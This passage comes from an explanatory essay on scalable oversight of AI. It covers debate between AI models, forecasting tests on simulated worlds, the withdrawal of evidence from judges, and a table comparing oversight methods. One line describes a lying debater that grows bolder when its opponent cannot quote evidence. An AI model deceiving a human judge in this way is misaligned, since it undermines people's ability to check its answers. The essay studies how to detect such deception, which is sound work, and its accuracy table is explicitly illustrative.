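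Models made some of the same mistakes on real data as in the simulations. When they gave a quantity in the strategy game a 25% chance of exceeding a certain level, it exceeded that level in 55.8% of long-range cases. In historical US measles data, the figure was 82.3%. But the simulators are much simpler than the world, and Lee and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether training on simulations improves real forecasts.

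Researchers tested models forecasting alone, not debating. In a debate version, Alice and Bob could see the simulator's complete state while the council saw only the report. Researchers could then measure whether the debate moved the council's forecast towards the true probability. This method would not help with the value question, because a simulator can count flooded houses but can't determine how much they should matter.

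### Taking the evidence away

Another test starts with questions that have an answer key and gradually removes what the judge can inspect. For example, Alice and Bob could debate a hidden story under four sets of rules. At first they can show any number of verified quotes, then three, then one, and finally none. The judge always starts out equally ignorant, which avoids a problem in the earlier comparison of debates with and without a hidden article. These made-up results show what researchers could learn:

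| What the judge can inspect | Accuracy if debate depends on quotations | Accuracy if argument also helps |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of verified quotes | 85% | 85% |
| Three | 75% | 80% |
| One | 60% | 75% |
| None | 50% | 70% |

If accuracy fell to 50%, there would be little reason to trust debate on questions without evidence. If it stayed at 70%, researchers could examine what the judges relied on, such as contradictions or unanswered objections. They should also run consultancy at every level to see whether the second debater still helps. The debaters should have time to adapt to each set of rules, because a liar may become bolder when the opponent has nothing to quote.

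Even the last row would probably be too optimistic for a forecast, because the honest debater still knows what happened in the story and can describe it in detail, while nobody can describe the harbour in 2035.

The first debate experiment included a small version of this test. When Irving and colleagues cut the number of revealed pixels from six to four, the judge's accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, compared with about 11 when the pixels were random. The debaters made up for some of the lost evidence by choosing pixels well, but the judge still had some evidence to go on. None of the experiments described so far that used debates in words removed evidence step by step from the same questions, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done so. Lee and colleagues suggest varying how much of a simulated world forecasters can see, but their proposal doesn't include a debate.

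### Which methods fit which questions

This table also includes waiting for forecasts to resolve and the two kinds of sandwiching. The last column covers only the studies described so far.

| Method | Forecast | Distant consequence | Value | Answer nobody can recognise | Tried with debate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Find contradictions | Find contradictions | Find conflicts, which may not be errors | Find contradictions | Yes |
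| Bayesian truth serum | Rewards honest opinions | Rewards honest opinions | Rewards honest opinions | Helps if some people notice a clue | No |
| Peer prediction | Rewards informative answers | Rewards informative answers | Doubtful, given the humanities results | Helps if some answers are informative | No |
| Reciprocal scoring | Worked in a short-range test | Possible, but hard to confirm | Measures agreement | Helps if the panel has relevant skill | No |
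| Self-resolving markets | Possible in theory | Possible in theory | No true outcome to predict | Possible in theory | No |
| Simulated worlds | Give true probabilities inside the simulation | Same, with and without the wall | No help | Only for what the simulator includes | No |
| Withdrawing evidence | Indirect test | Indirect test | Little help | Indirect test | Partly, with images |
| Waiting for resolution | Gives the outcome | Too late | No help | Only if an outcome reveals the answer | No |
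| Ordinary sandwiching | No help | No help | No help | Practice on questions experts can still judge | Yes, with answer keys instead of experts |
| Specification sandwiching | No help | No help | Uses the person's later judgment | No help | No |
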